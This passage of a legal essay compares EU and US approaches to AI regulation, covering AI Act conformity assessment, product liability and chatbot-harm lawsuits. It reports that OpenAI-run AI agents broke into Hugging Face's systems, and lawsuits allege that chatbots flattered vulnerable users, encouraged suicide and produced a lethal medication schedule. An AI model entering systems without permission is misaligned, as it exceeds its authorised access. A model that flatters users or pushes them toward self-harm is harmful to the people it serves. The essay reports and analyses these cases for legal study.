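Article 43 sets stricter rules for biometric systems, which include software that picks out faces in a crowd, sorts people by physical traits or infers their emotions. A developer that has fully applied official standards can either assess the system itself or use a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a member state to do such assessments. A developer that hasn't fully applied the standards, or can't because they don't exist yet, must use a notified body.

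Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to monitor the quality system. It can refuse to issue a certificate or withdraw one later. This procedure is step 4 on the scale.

The Act goes further for a few biometric systems. If a system needs an outside assessment and police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, a public authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. The developer can't supply the system without that authority's certificate, which amounts to government approval (step 5).

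AI inside a physical product is usually assessed under the product's existing rules. Under Article 6(1), such a system is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product. An AI system that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone might qualify. Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment the lift already needs, rather than requiring a separate one.

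Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows official standards. The 2026 amendment confirmed that adding AI does not remove this option, as long as the manufacturer also follows standards that cover all the AI requirements. Embedded AI can therefore be at step 3 or step 4, depending on the product. The Act leaves most of the detail for cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery to separate product laws.

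The amendment also made the Commission responsible for assessing high-risk systems that need outside assessment and either run on a general-purpose model from the same company or belong to a very large online platform. The Commission must have notified bodies do this work on its behalf. This comes close to step 5, but the rule covers few systems because it excludes AI in regulated products, and most other high-risk systems need no outside assessment.

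The hiring tool might not stay at step 3. Article 43(6) lets the Commission move other listed uses, including hiring, to the notified-body procedure by a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Commission would have to consider whether self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### General-purpose models

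A *general-purpose model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks, and other companies often build products on top of it. The Act regulates general-purpose models separately because nobody can list all their uses in advance.

Article 53 applies to nearly all of these models. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation to show the authorities on request;
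- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model openly, with its internal parameters, don't have to meet the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will (Article 52). Since developers plan their training runs, the notice will usually be due before release.

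Developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft or tampering (Article 55). They can show compliance by following a code of practice. A developer that prefers another method must show the Commission that the method is adequate, but these articles don't require the developer to wait for the Commission's decision before releasing the model.

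Ordinary general-purpose models are at step 1 because the published summary is the main thing the law requires of every developer. Those with systemic risk are at step 3. Their self-assessment is looser than the hiring tool's because the developer signs no declaration of conformity and the model carries no CE mark. If something goes wrong once people are using the model, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it under Article 93.

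### How much of this is licensing

| AI system | Who checks it before release | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tools and most other listed uses | The developer | 3 |
| Biometric systems, official standards fully applied | The developer or a notified body | 3 or 4 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 4 |
| Other biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | A public authority | 5 |
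| Safety components in products such as lifts | Depends on the product's own rules | 3 or 4 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | 3 |
| Other general-purpose models | Nobody, but the developer must publish a training summary | 1 |

The Act requires very little licensing. Public authorities must approve trials on real people, some police systems and certain police uses of facial recognition. Almost all other developers can release a system once they, or a notified body, have concluded that it complies. The Act fits the weaker version of the legal-family prediction, in which civil-law governments impose duties before release but don't require permission.

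The bans are harder to classify as licensing or liability. They are stricter than licensing because a developer can't get permission for a banned system, but each ban covers only the use it names and does not require the authorities to review anything else.

The Act also gives private organisations a large role. Standards bodies write the detailed tests, and many notified bodies are companies that charge for their work. La Porta and colleagues associate civil law with replacing private arrangements with outcomes the state prefers. That description fits the Act's aims better than its methods.

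### The 2026 postponement

The amendment, which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated it from a larger package of digital reforms to finish it before 2 August, when most high-risk duties were due to begin.

The European Union postponed the duties for stand-alone systems such as the hiring tool from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the amendment's preamble, it attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Both problems come from the Act's design. It is difficult for companies to assess their own systems before the standards specify what to measure.

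By early December 2026, the following parts of the Act applied:

- Eight bans, in force since February 2025, cover practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work. A ninth began on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later.
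- Since August 2026, developers of chatbots have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Systems already on sale before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.
- Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, a duty that the amendment softened.

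The ninth ban covers apps made to produce such material, as well as any system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer of an ordinary image generator therefore has to check its safeguards before release or risk selling a banned product.

The hiring tool needs no conformity assessment under the Act in December 2026. The amendment did not postpone the articles on assessment and registration, but they have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk begin to apply. If the tool interviews applicants through a chatbot, it has to disclose that it is AI, which puts it at step 1. The strictest AI-specific pre-release duties now in force apply to the most capable general-purpose models.

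Some hiring tools will also be exempt from the later duties. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one company launched a hiring tool in November 2027 and another launched an equally good one in January 2028, only the second would need an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

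The law firm Cooley reports that the Parliament and the member governments rejected the Commission's proposal to end registration for listed systems that their developers consider exempt. They only simplified the registration form.

Even so, the amendment moved the EU's treatment of hiring tools from step 3 to step 1 for 16 months. The member states' legal traditions did not change in July 2026, so they can't account for the move.

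### Other explanations for the EU's choice

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and they give it no general power over AI. The original Act relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the single market work, and the 2026 amendment relies on it too.

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU pass single-market rules, suits requirements that products must meet before sale. If Italy and Poland tested hiring tools differently, a developer would need to complete two procedures. Under the Act, the developer can sell in all 27 member states after one assessment. A common liability rule would not achieve this, because each country could still impose its own tests. But the EU has also used its single-market powers to require central approval of many new medicines,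 so Article 114 does not explain why it chose self-assessment here.

The EU's product-safety rules explain that choice better. In 1985, European governments agreed on a new way to regulate ordinary goods: EU law would set the essential safety requirements, and private standards bodies would work out the technical details. Most manufacturers would check their own products, while an outside body would check riskier ones. The AI Act follows this model closely, including the CE mark and the notified bodies, so most of its duties are at step 3 and some are at step 4. Most of the table above could have been predicted from how the EU regulates toys and lifts.

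The product-safety model can operate in a common-law country, since the United Kingdom applied it for more than thirty years as a member state. The model may still be a civil-law creation, as a defender of legal origins might argue, because civil-law countries were the majority when the EU adopted it. But the 1985 reform reduced the technical detail in legislation and left more of it to private bodies, which is not an obvious example of the civil-law style that La Porta and colleagues describe.

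A third explanation is that the EU has limited power over compensation for injury, which is still largely governed by national law. The AI Act mostly doesn't address the subject. Articles 57 and 60, for instance, keep companies liable under existing EU and national liability law for harm caused during tests.

Article 7 also shows how little weight the Act gives to lawsuits. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must ask whether existing EU law provides effective remedies, "with the exclusion of claims for damages". It must therefore ignore damages claims at this step even if they work well, whereas Shavell's theory treats effective damages claims as a reason to regulate less.

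Limited power can't be the whole reason, though, because the EU can legislate on liability when its members agree. It has had common rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and replaced them with a new Product Liability Directive in 2024.

The product-safety model is the most convincing of these explanations because it accounts for the specific procedures in the Act, while a general preference for state control would fit almost any procedures. Civil law may still have had some influence. The EU made one choice under all these conditions at once, so its example can't separate their effects.

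### Disagreement within the EU

The AI Act binds common-law Ireland and Cyprus, whose mixed system includes a lot of English private law, in the same way as civil-law France, with one exception. Some provisions on police use of biometrics do not bind Ireland because it has an opt-out in the EU treaties. Denmark, a civil-law country, has a similar opt-out, so legal family does not explain the difference.

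Neither Ireland nor Cyprus could have blocked the Act alone, but their representatives joined those of the other 25 governments in endorsing the final text in February 2024. Cyprus was chairing the Council, where the governments vote, when the Council approved the 2026 amendment, and an Irish minister signed the amendment a few days later. The chair rotates on a fixed schedule, so these roles are weak evidence of either country's preferences.

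Governments' positions during the negotiations are more informative. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on *foundation models*, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. Developers would have had to publish *model cards*, documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, but would have faced no penalties at first.

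A simple legal-family account does not easily explain this. In the 1999 survey of business entry, all three countries required far more procedures to open a company than the United States did. Yet their governments wanted something close to step 1 for the most capable AI models. They accepted binding duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, so they were not against regulating AI in general.

Economic interest is a more likely reason. The French and German governments hoped that their countries' young AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American developers, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules for models. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models, reserved the heaviest duties for models that pose systemic risk, and let developers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

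## Liability for AI harm in European law

The EU's main law on compensation for people injured by AI is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which it adopted in October 2024. Unlike the AI Act, the directive works through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

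The European Union's 1985 rules made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces those rules, counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a distant server. It treats the developer as the manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

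Information is not a product, so an e-book with a dangerous recipe falls outside the directive. How this applies to a chatbot that gives the same recipe is less clear, because the chatbot is a product but a court might treat its answer as information.

### An injured user sues the maker

Suppose a home exercise machine uses AI to watch its user through a camera and choose the weight. In the third week it adds 15 kilograms between two lifts, and the user, Ana, tears a shoulder tendon and misses three months of work. The maker says that the increase suited her recent performance and that she was lifting badly.

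Ana must prove her injury and losses, and that a defect in the machine caused them. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, including lapses of concentration, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the maker of Ana's machine can't escape liability by showing that nobody programmed the increase.

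The maker holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, Ana must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and the weights recorded in the machine's app. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the maker to present technical material in an understandable form.

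Article 10 also requires courts to presume some things in her favour, unless the maker proves otherwise:

- If the maker fails to disclose evidence as required, the court presumes a defect.
- The same applies if the machine breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use, like a glass bottle that explodes.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.
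- If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex, Ana only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury.

The rule on excessive difficulty probably matters most for AI, since national courts often require proof to a high degree of probability. Ana doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

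The presumption about safety rules links the directive to the AI Act. A company that breaches a safety duty under the Act risks a fine and may also find it harder to defend a lawsuit. When the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, it therefore also postponed some help for claimants.

Ordinary fault rules differ between countries, but Ana's task would typically compare like this:

| Question | Under the directive | Under an ordinary fault rule |
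|---|---|---|
| What was wrong? | The machine was less safe than the public is entitled to expect | The maker was careless, for example in testing |
| What caused the injury? | The defect | The carelessness |
| Can she see the maker's evidence? | Yes, once her claim is plausible | Depends on national procedure |
| What if the software is too complex? | Showing that a defect or causal link is likely can be enough | She may lose, unless national law eases the proof |

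If the maker's files show that it did more testing than any rival, but the camera misjudges people in loose sleeves, the maker could well win under a fault rule because it took reasonable care. Ana could still win under the directive because the machine was unsafe.

In most member states, the maker can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That defence would fail here, because a test with loose sleeves would have revealed it. It could matter more for AI failures that no known test can find. The maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court can reduce the award if Ana was partly at fault, but neither the sales contract nor national law may cap it.

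For the harms it covers, the directive is at the top of the liability scale. It is somewhat less strict than the rule for the demolition firm in the first section, because it requires the injured person to prove a defect, which the firm's neighbour doesn't have to do.

Ana might still go unpaid if the maker has no money. If a separate company supplied the faulty AI software, she can claim the full amount from either firm, and if the maker is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer. But the directive doesn't require any of these firms to carry insurance, and it allows but doesn't require member states to set up funds for victims of insolvent firms. The judgment-proof problem in Shavell's theory therefore remains.

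### Which losses count

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Claimants can recover resulting financial losses, such as lost income. National law determines whether they also receive compensation for pain and suffering.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim for their own losses, so a business must use other law if an AI system damages its factory. The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. A company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone,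 but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

These limits matter for the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant because she is a woman, she has no claim under the directive and must rely on other law, such as national rules against discrimination. The Act's duties and strict liability both apply to an AI system that stops lift doors from closing on someone, but they overlap much less in hiring or education, where the typical harm is an unfair decision.

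### Which countries are ready

*EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that by late summer 2026 Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished *transposition*, which means writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law in early October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. At least four countries had therefore passed their laws by early December. The Netherlands may be another, since Welingelichte Kringen told Dutch readers on 30 November, in *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026), that they could hold makers of faulty updates liable from 9 December.

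Other countries will be late. Sweden's proposed new product liability law would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a notice from the Swedish parliament, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

EU countries commonly implement directives late. Only four met the 2 December deadline for a directive protecting delivery and taxi drivers, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The Commission can act against late governments, but the process is slow. When many governments missed deadlines for energy and other laws, the Commission sent formal letters giving them two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states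 for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

Delay means that the outcome of a claim can depend on where the claimant lives. If Ana bought her machine in Germany on 15 December, she could use the new rules on evidence. If she bought it in Austria, she would probably have to sue under the old product liability law. That law also imposes strict liability and covers the machine as a physical object, but she would lack the new presumptions. Someone injured by a stand-alone app would be worse off, because a court might decide that the app was not a product.

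The EU's Court of Justice has long held that if a member state has not transposed a directive into national law, an individual cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and a claimant who loses out because of the delay may be able to sue the state. Both routes are less certain than a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

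Throughout the EU, an AI system released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 product liability rules unless a substantial modification makes it a new product in law. A software update or the system's own continued learning can amount to such a modification.

Legal tradition doesn't explain which countries are late. In the late-summer count, France (civil law) and Ireland (common law) were both at the early stage, while Cyprus (mixed law) already had a draft.

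### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for some harms that product liability leaves out. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, would have presumed that a developer's or user's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The directive could have helped someone whom a hiring tool had unlawfully rejected, for example. The proposal belonged in the middle of the liability scale.

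The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The argument returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 22 October, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over it in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and wanted it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green from outside von der Leyen's core majority, argued that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. She compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, which people would call "cheap, dangerous junk". She also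 wanted a new law to cover testing and development.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, replied that the EU needed less regulation and that the Act was already a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that at a summit in Dublin the week before, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly described the Act as sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

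Supporters of new liability rules have the better argument about gaps in existing law. Hugging Face could not claim for its losses under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company, and a fine under the AI Act would go to the authorities. Kokalari's point about competitiveness is separate. New liability rules would add to companies' costs, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to begin, so it is hard to know how much harm those duties will prevent.

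Kokalari's reasoning resembles the legal-family prediction, since she treated rules before release as a substitute for liability. But the disagreement was mainly political. All these members come from civil-law or mixed systems, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that the German centre-right member Axel Voss was among those who saw gaps in the existing law.

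The EU has also scaled back liability outside AI. In 2026, it dropped a requirement for member states to make companies liable for breaching their duties to check for human rights abuses in their supply chains. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) argues that member states should create such liability anyway and make sure victims can pursue damages effectively in European courts.

### Strong rules and weaker courts

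The EU, a mostly civil-law bloc, has strengthened both prior control and liability, which are alternatives under the prediction. It passed the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive in the same year, using the same treaty power over the single market. An AI product that injures someone can be subject to mandatory checks before release and to strict liability afterwards. The EU did not strengthen liability for discrimination or purely financial harm, but its strict liability for defective products is much older than its AI rules.

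A defender of the prediction could reply that generous liability rules matter little if few victims sue. La Porta and colleagues found that court procedures are more formal in civil-law countries, and several features of European litigation support this argument.

One is access to evidence. Many European countries have traditionally limited *discovery*, the process by which each side obtains the other's documents. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government acknowledged that the directive goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. The directive still leaves pre-trial disclosure, and how specific a request must be, to national law. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft does not, and it rules out fines for companies that refuse to comply.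 A Finnish company that withheld evidence would still risk having its product presumed defective, which may deter it more than a small fine would.

The directive also limits damages to compensation for losses, so it doesn't offer the higher awards that, in Shavell's theory, could make up for victims who never sue.

Collective actions could help more victims claim compensation. Many claims, such as those of users whose photos an update has deleted, are too small to justify individual lawsuits. EU law already lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, but the Product Liability Directive does not change this system, and national schemes differ.

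The reply makes a reasonable point about how much Europe relies on lawsuits, which the liability scale doesn't measure. But the claim that civil-law governments choose prior control instead of liability still fails, because the EU wrote the new rules on evidence specifically to make claims easier to win. Businesses also expect the rules to have an effect. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, and that business leaders and lawyers at a meeting in March 2026 warned of more litigation if countries applied the directive differently from one another.

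Court judgments should provide better evidence. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in cases under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. By December 2030, the Commission must also evaluate how the directive is working, including a comparison with other developed countries.

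## Lawsuits over AI harm in the United States

The United States should be the easiest case for the legal-family prediction, since it is a common-law country with no comprehensive federal AI statute, and people who blame AI for a death or injury are suing. But the best-known cases have either settled or are still at an early stage, so American judges have not yet decided several questions that the EU's Product Liability Directive answers.

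### What an injured person has to prove

State law governs most injury claims, so the rules differ across the country. If Ana, who tore a shoulder tendon on an AI exercise machine, had bought it in California, she could make three claims at once.

*Negligence*, the ordinary fault claim, is at the bottom of the liability scale. Ana would have to show that the maker owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. Carelessness is hard to prove with AI because there are few accepted standards for how much testing is enough.

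A *design defect* claim concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. California's Supreme Court introduced strict liability for defective products in 1963, more than twenty years before the EU's first directive on the subject. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once Ana shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

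Many other states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Ana's expert would have to show that different training or an extra safeguard would have stopped the machine from adding 15 kilograms. That can be hard when an AI system behaves differently from one session to the next, or when the maker has updated it since the accident.

To prove *failure to warn*, Ana would have to show that the maker knew or should have known that its camera misjudged people in loose sleeves, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a warning would have prevented her injury. Some claims fail on the last point. In Florida, a customer who never read the label can't claim that its wording caused the injury, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) noted in a case about a chatbot.

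Causation is harder to prove when the injury is psychological. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes a California case in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. The family has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in his life, although his conversations with it may provide an unusually full record.

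Some families also claim *negligence per se*, in which breaking a safety law helps to establish carelessness. This claim falls in the middle of the liability scale. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, counted such claims in four of eight early cases against OpenAI. All four rely on a California law against deliberately helping someone commit suicide. The families may struggle to prove that the help was deliberate, since a company may not have intended what its chatbot wrote.

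### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year after using the company's app, Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, their former employer, which had since rehired them.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

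Character Technologies argued that its app was not a product because it was software and not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games.

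In her order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms. She did not extend this treatment to complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

That line may be hard to apply. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. The schedule is information, so under Conway's approach the parents would need to trace it to a design choice, such as a missing safeguard. It is similarly unclear how the EU directive applies to a chatbot that gives a dangerous recipe.

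The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive. She cited Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves that choice to an AI tool.

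The free-speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway's analysis was "cursory" and that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection has some merit, because a chatbot's answer can convey an idea to its reader regardless of how the words were produced. A higher court might have settled the question, but defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

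Conway also kept Google in the case as an alleged maker of a component. Google would not have been liable just because the app used technology it had published, but Garcia alleged that Google had also supplied intellectual property and the computing infrastructure that the app depended on. She also alleged that Google's later deal with the founders left Character Technologies "a shell of a company", so a wealthy co-defendant could matter if the company could not pay a judgment. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that Google's role might look quite different once the parties produced evidence.

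They never had to do so at trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. Because the cases settled, there is no finding on whether the app was defective. Conway's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

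### Section 230 and harm by other people

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In September 2026, a California judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scam apps in Google's app store, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may revise and refile their claims.

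Chatbot developers have a weaker argument for Section 230 protection. The scammers made their own apps, but OpenAI's model generates ChatGPT's answers, and Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content it helped create. Character Technologies did not raise this defence in its motion to dismiss, so the court in *Garcia* did not rule on it.

A developer can also argue that another person caused the harm. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

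This defence usually depends on whether the defendant could foresee the other person's act. In *Garcia*, Conway noted that a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone's suicide. But she found that Garcia had adequately pleaded a duty, because the defendants allegedly knew of the app's risks and could control them. A developer that stores a user's conversations may find it harder than most manufacturers to argue that it saw no sign of danger.

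### Raine and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the existing technology would help them prove that a safer design was possible.

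The most important American case of 2026 is probably the proceeding that absorbed *Raine*. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused the cases until that judge was appointed.

In their petition to group the lawsuits, the lawyers blamed ChatGPT's human-like manner, its tendency to flatter users and its ability to remember intimate details. They expected to examine terabytes of data and noted that appeals courts had said little about such claims.

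The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported about two dozen suits in July and said lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These rulings organise the litigation and do not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

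Related cases are also in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and the two deaths led to separate suits against OpenAI. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that on 13 April a federal judge refused to pause the case about Soelberg's suicide while a state court hears the case about his mother's death. The two courts could therefore reach different conclusions about his conversations with ChatGPT.

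| Case | Filed | Main reported ruling | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Most claims could go ahead (May 2025) | Settlement agreed, January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | August 2025 | Grouped with other ChatGPT cases (February 2026) | Before trial |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* (Soelberg's suicide) | December 2025 | No pause for the state case (April 2026) | Before trial |

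*Garcia* took seven months to reach its main ruling and about 15 months to settle. *Raine* had not reached trial by August 2026, almost a year after the family sued. Lawsuits can still influence a company before judgment. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. Her lawyer said this took less than one business day.

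A court order of this kind prevents harm instead of compensating for it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sought a much broader order in September 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, and it is not asking for damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

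### Governments as plaintiffs

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, including a proposed class action over children's data.

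A consumer-protection case like this can avoid some of the difficulty that families face, because the state can generally win by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But any penalties usually go to the state, so these suits do not fit the definition of liability as compensation for victims.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company that misleads people about safety, but this power does not require developers to get the agency's approval before releasing a model either. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer-protection violations.

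### Bills that would change the rules

Legislators are also trying to change what victims have to prove. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn and other product faults. It would also define AI systems as products, settling by statute a question that Conway had to work out from cases about games and apps. Congress had not passed the bill a year later.

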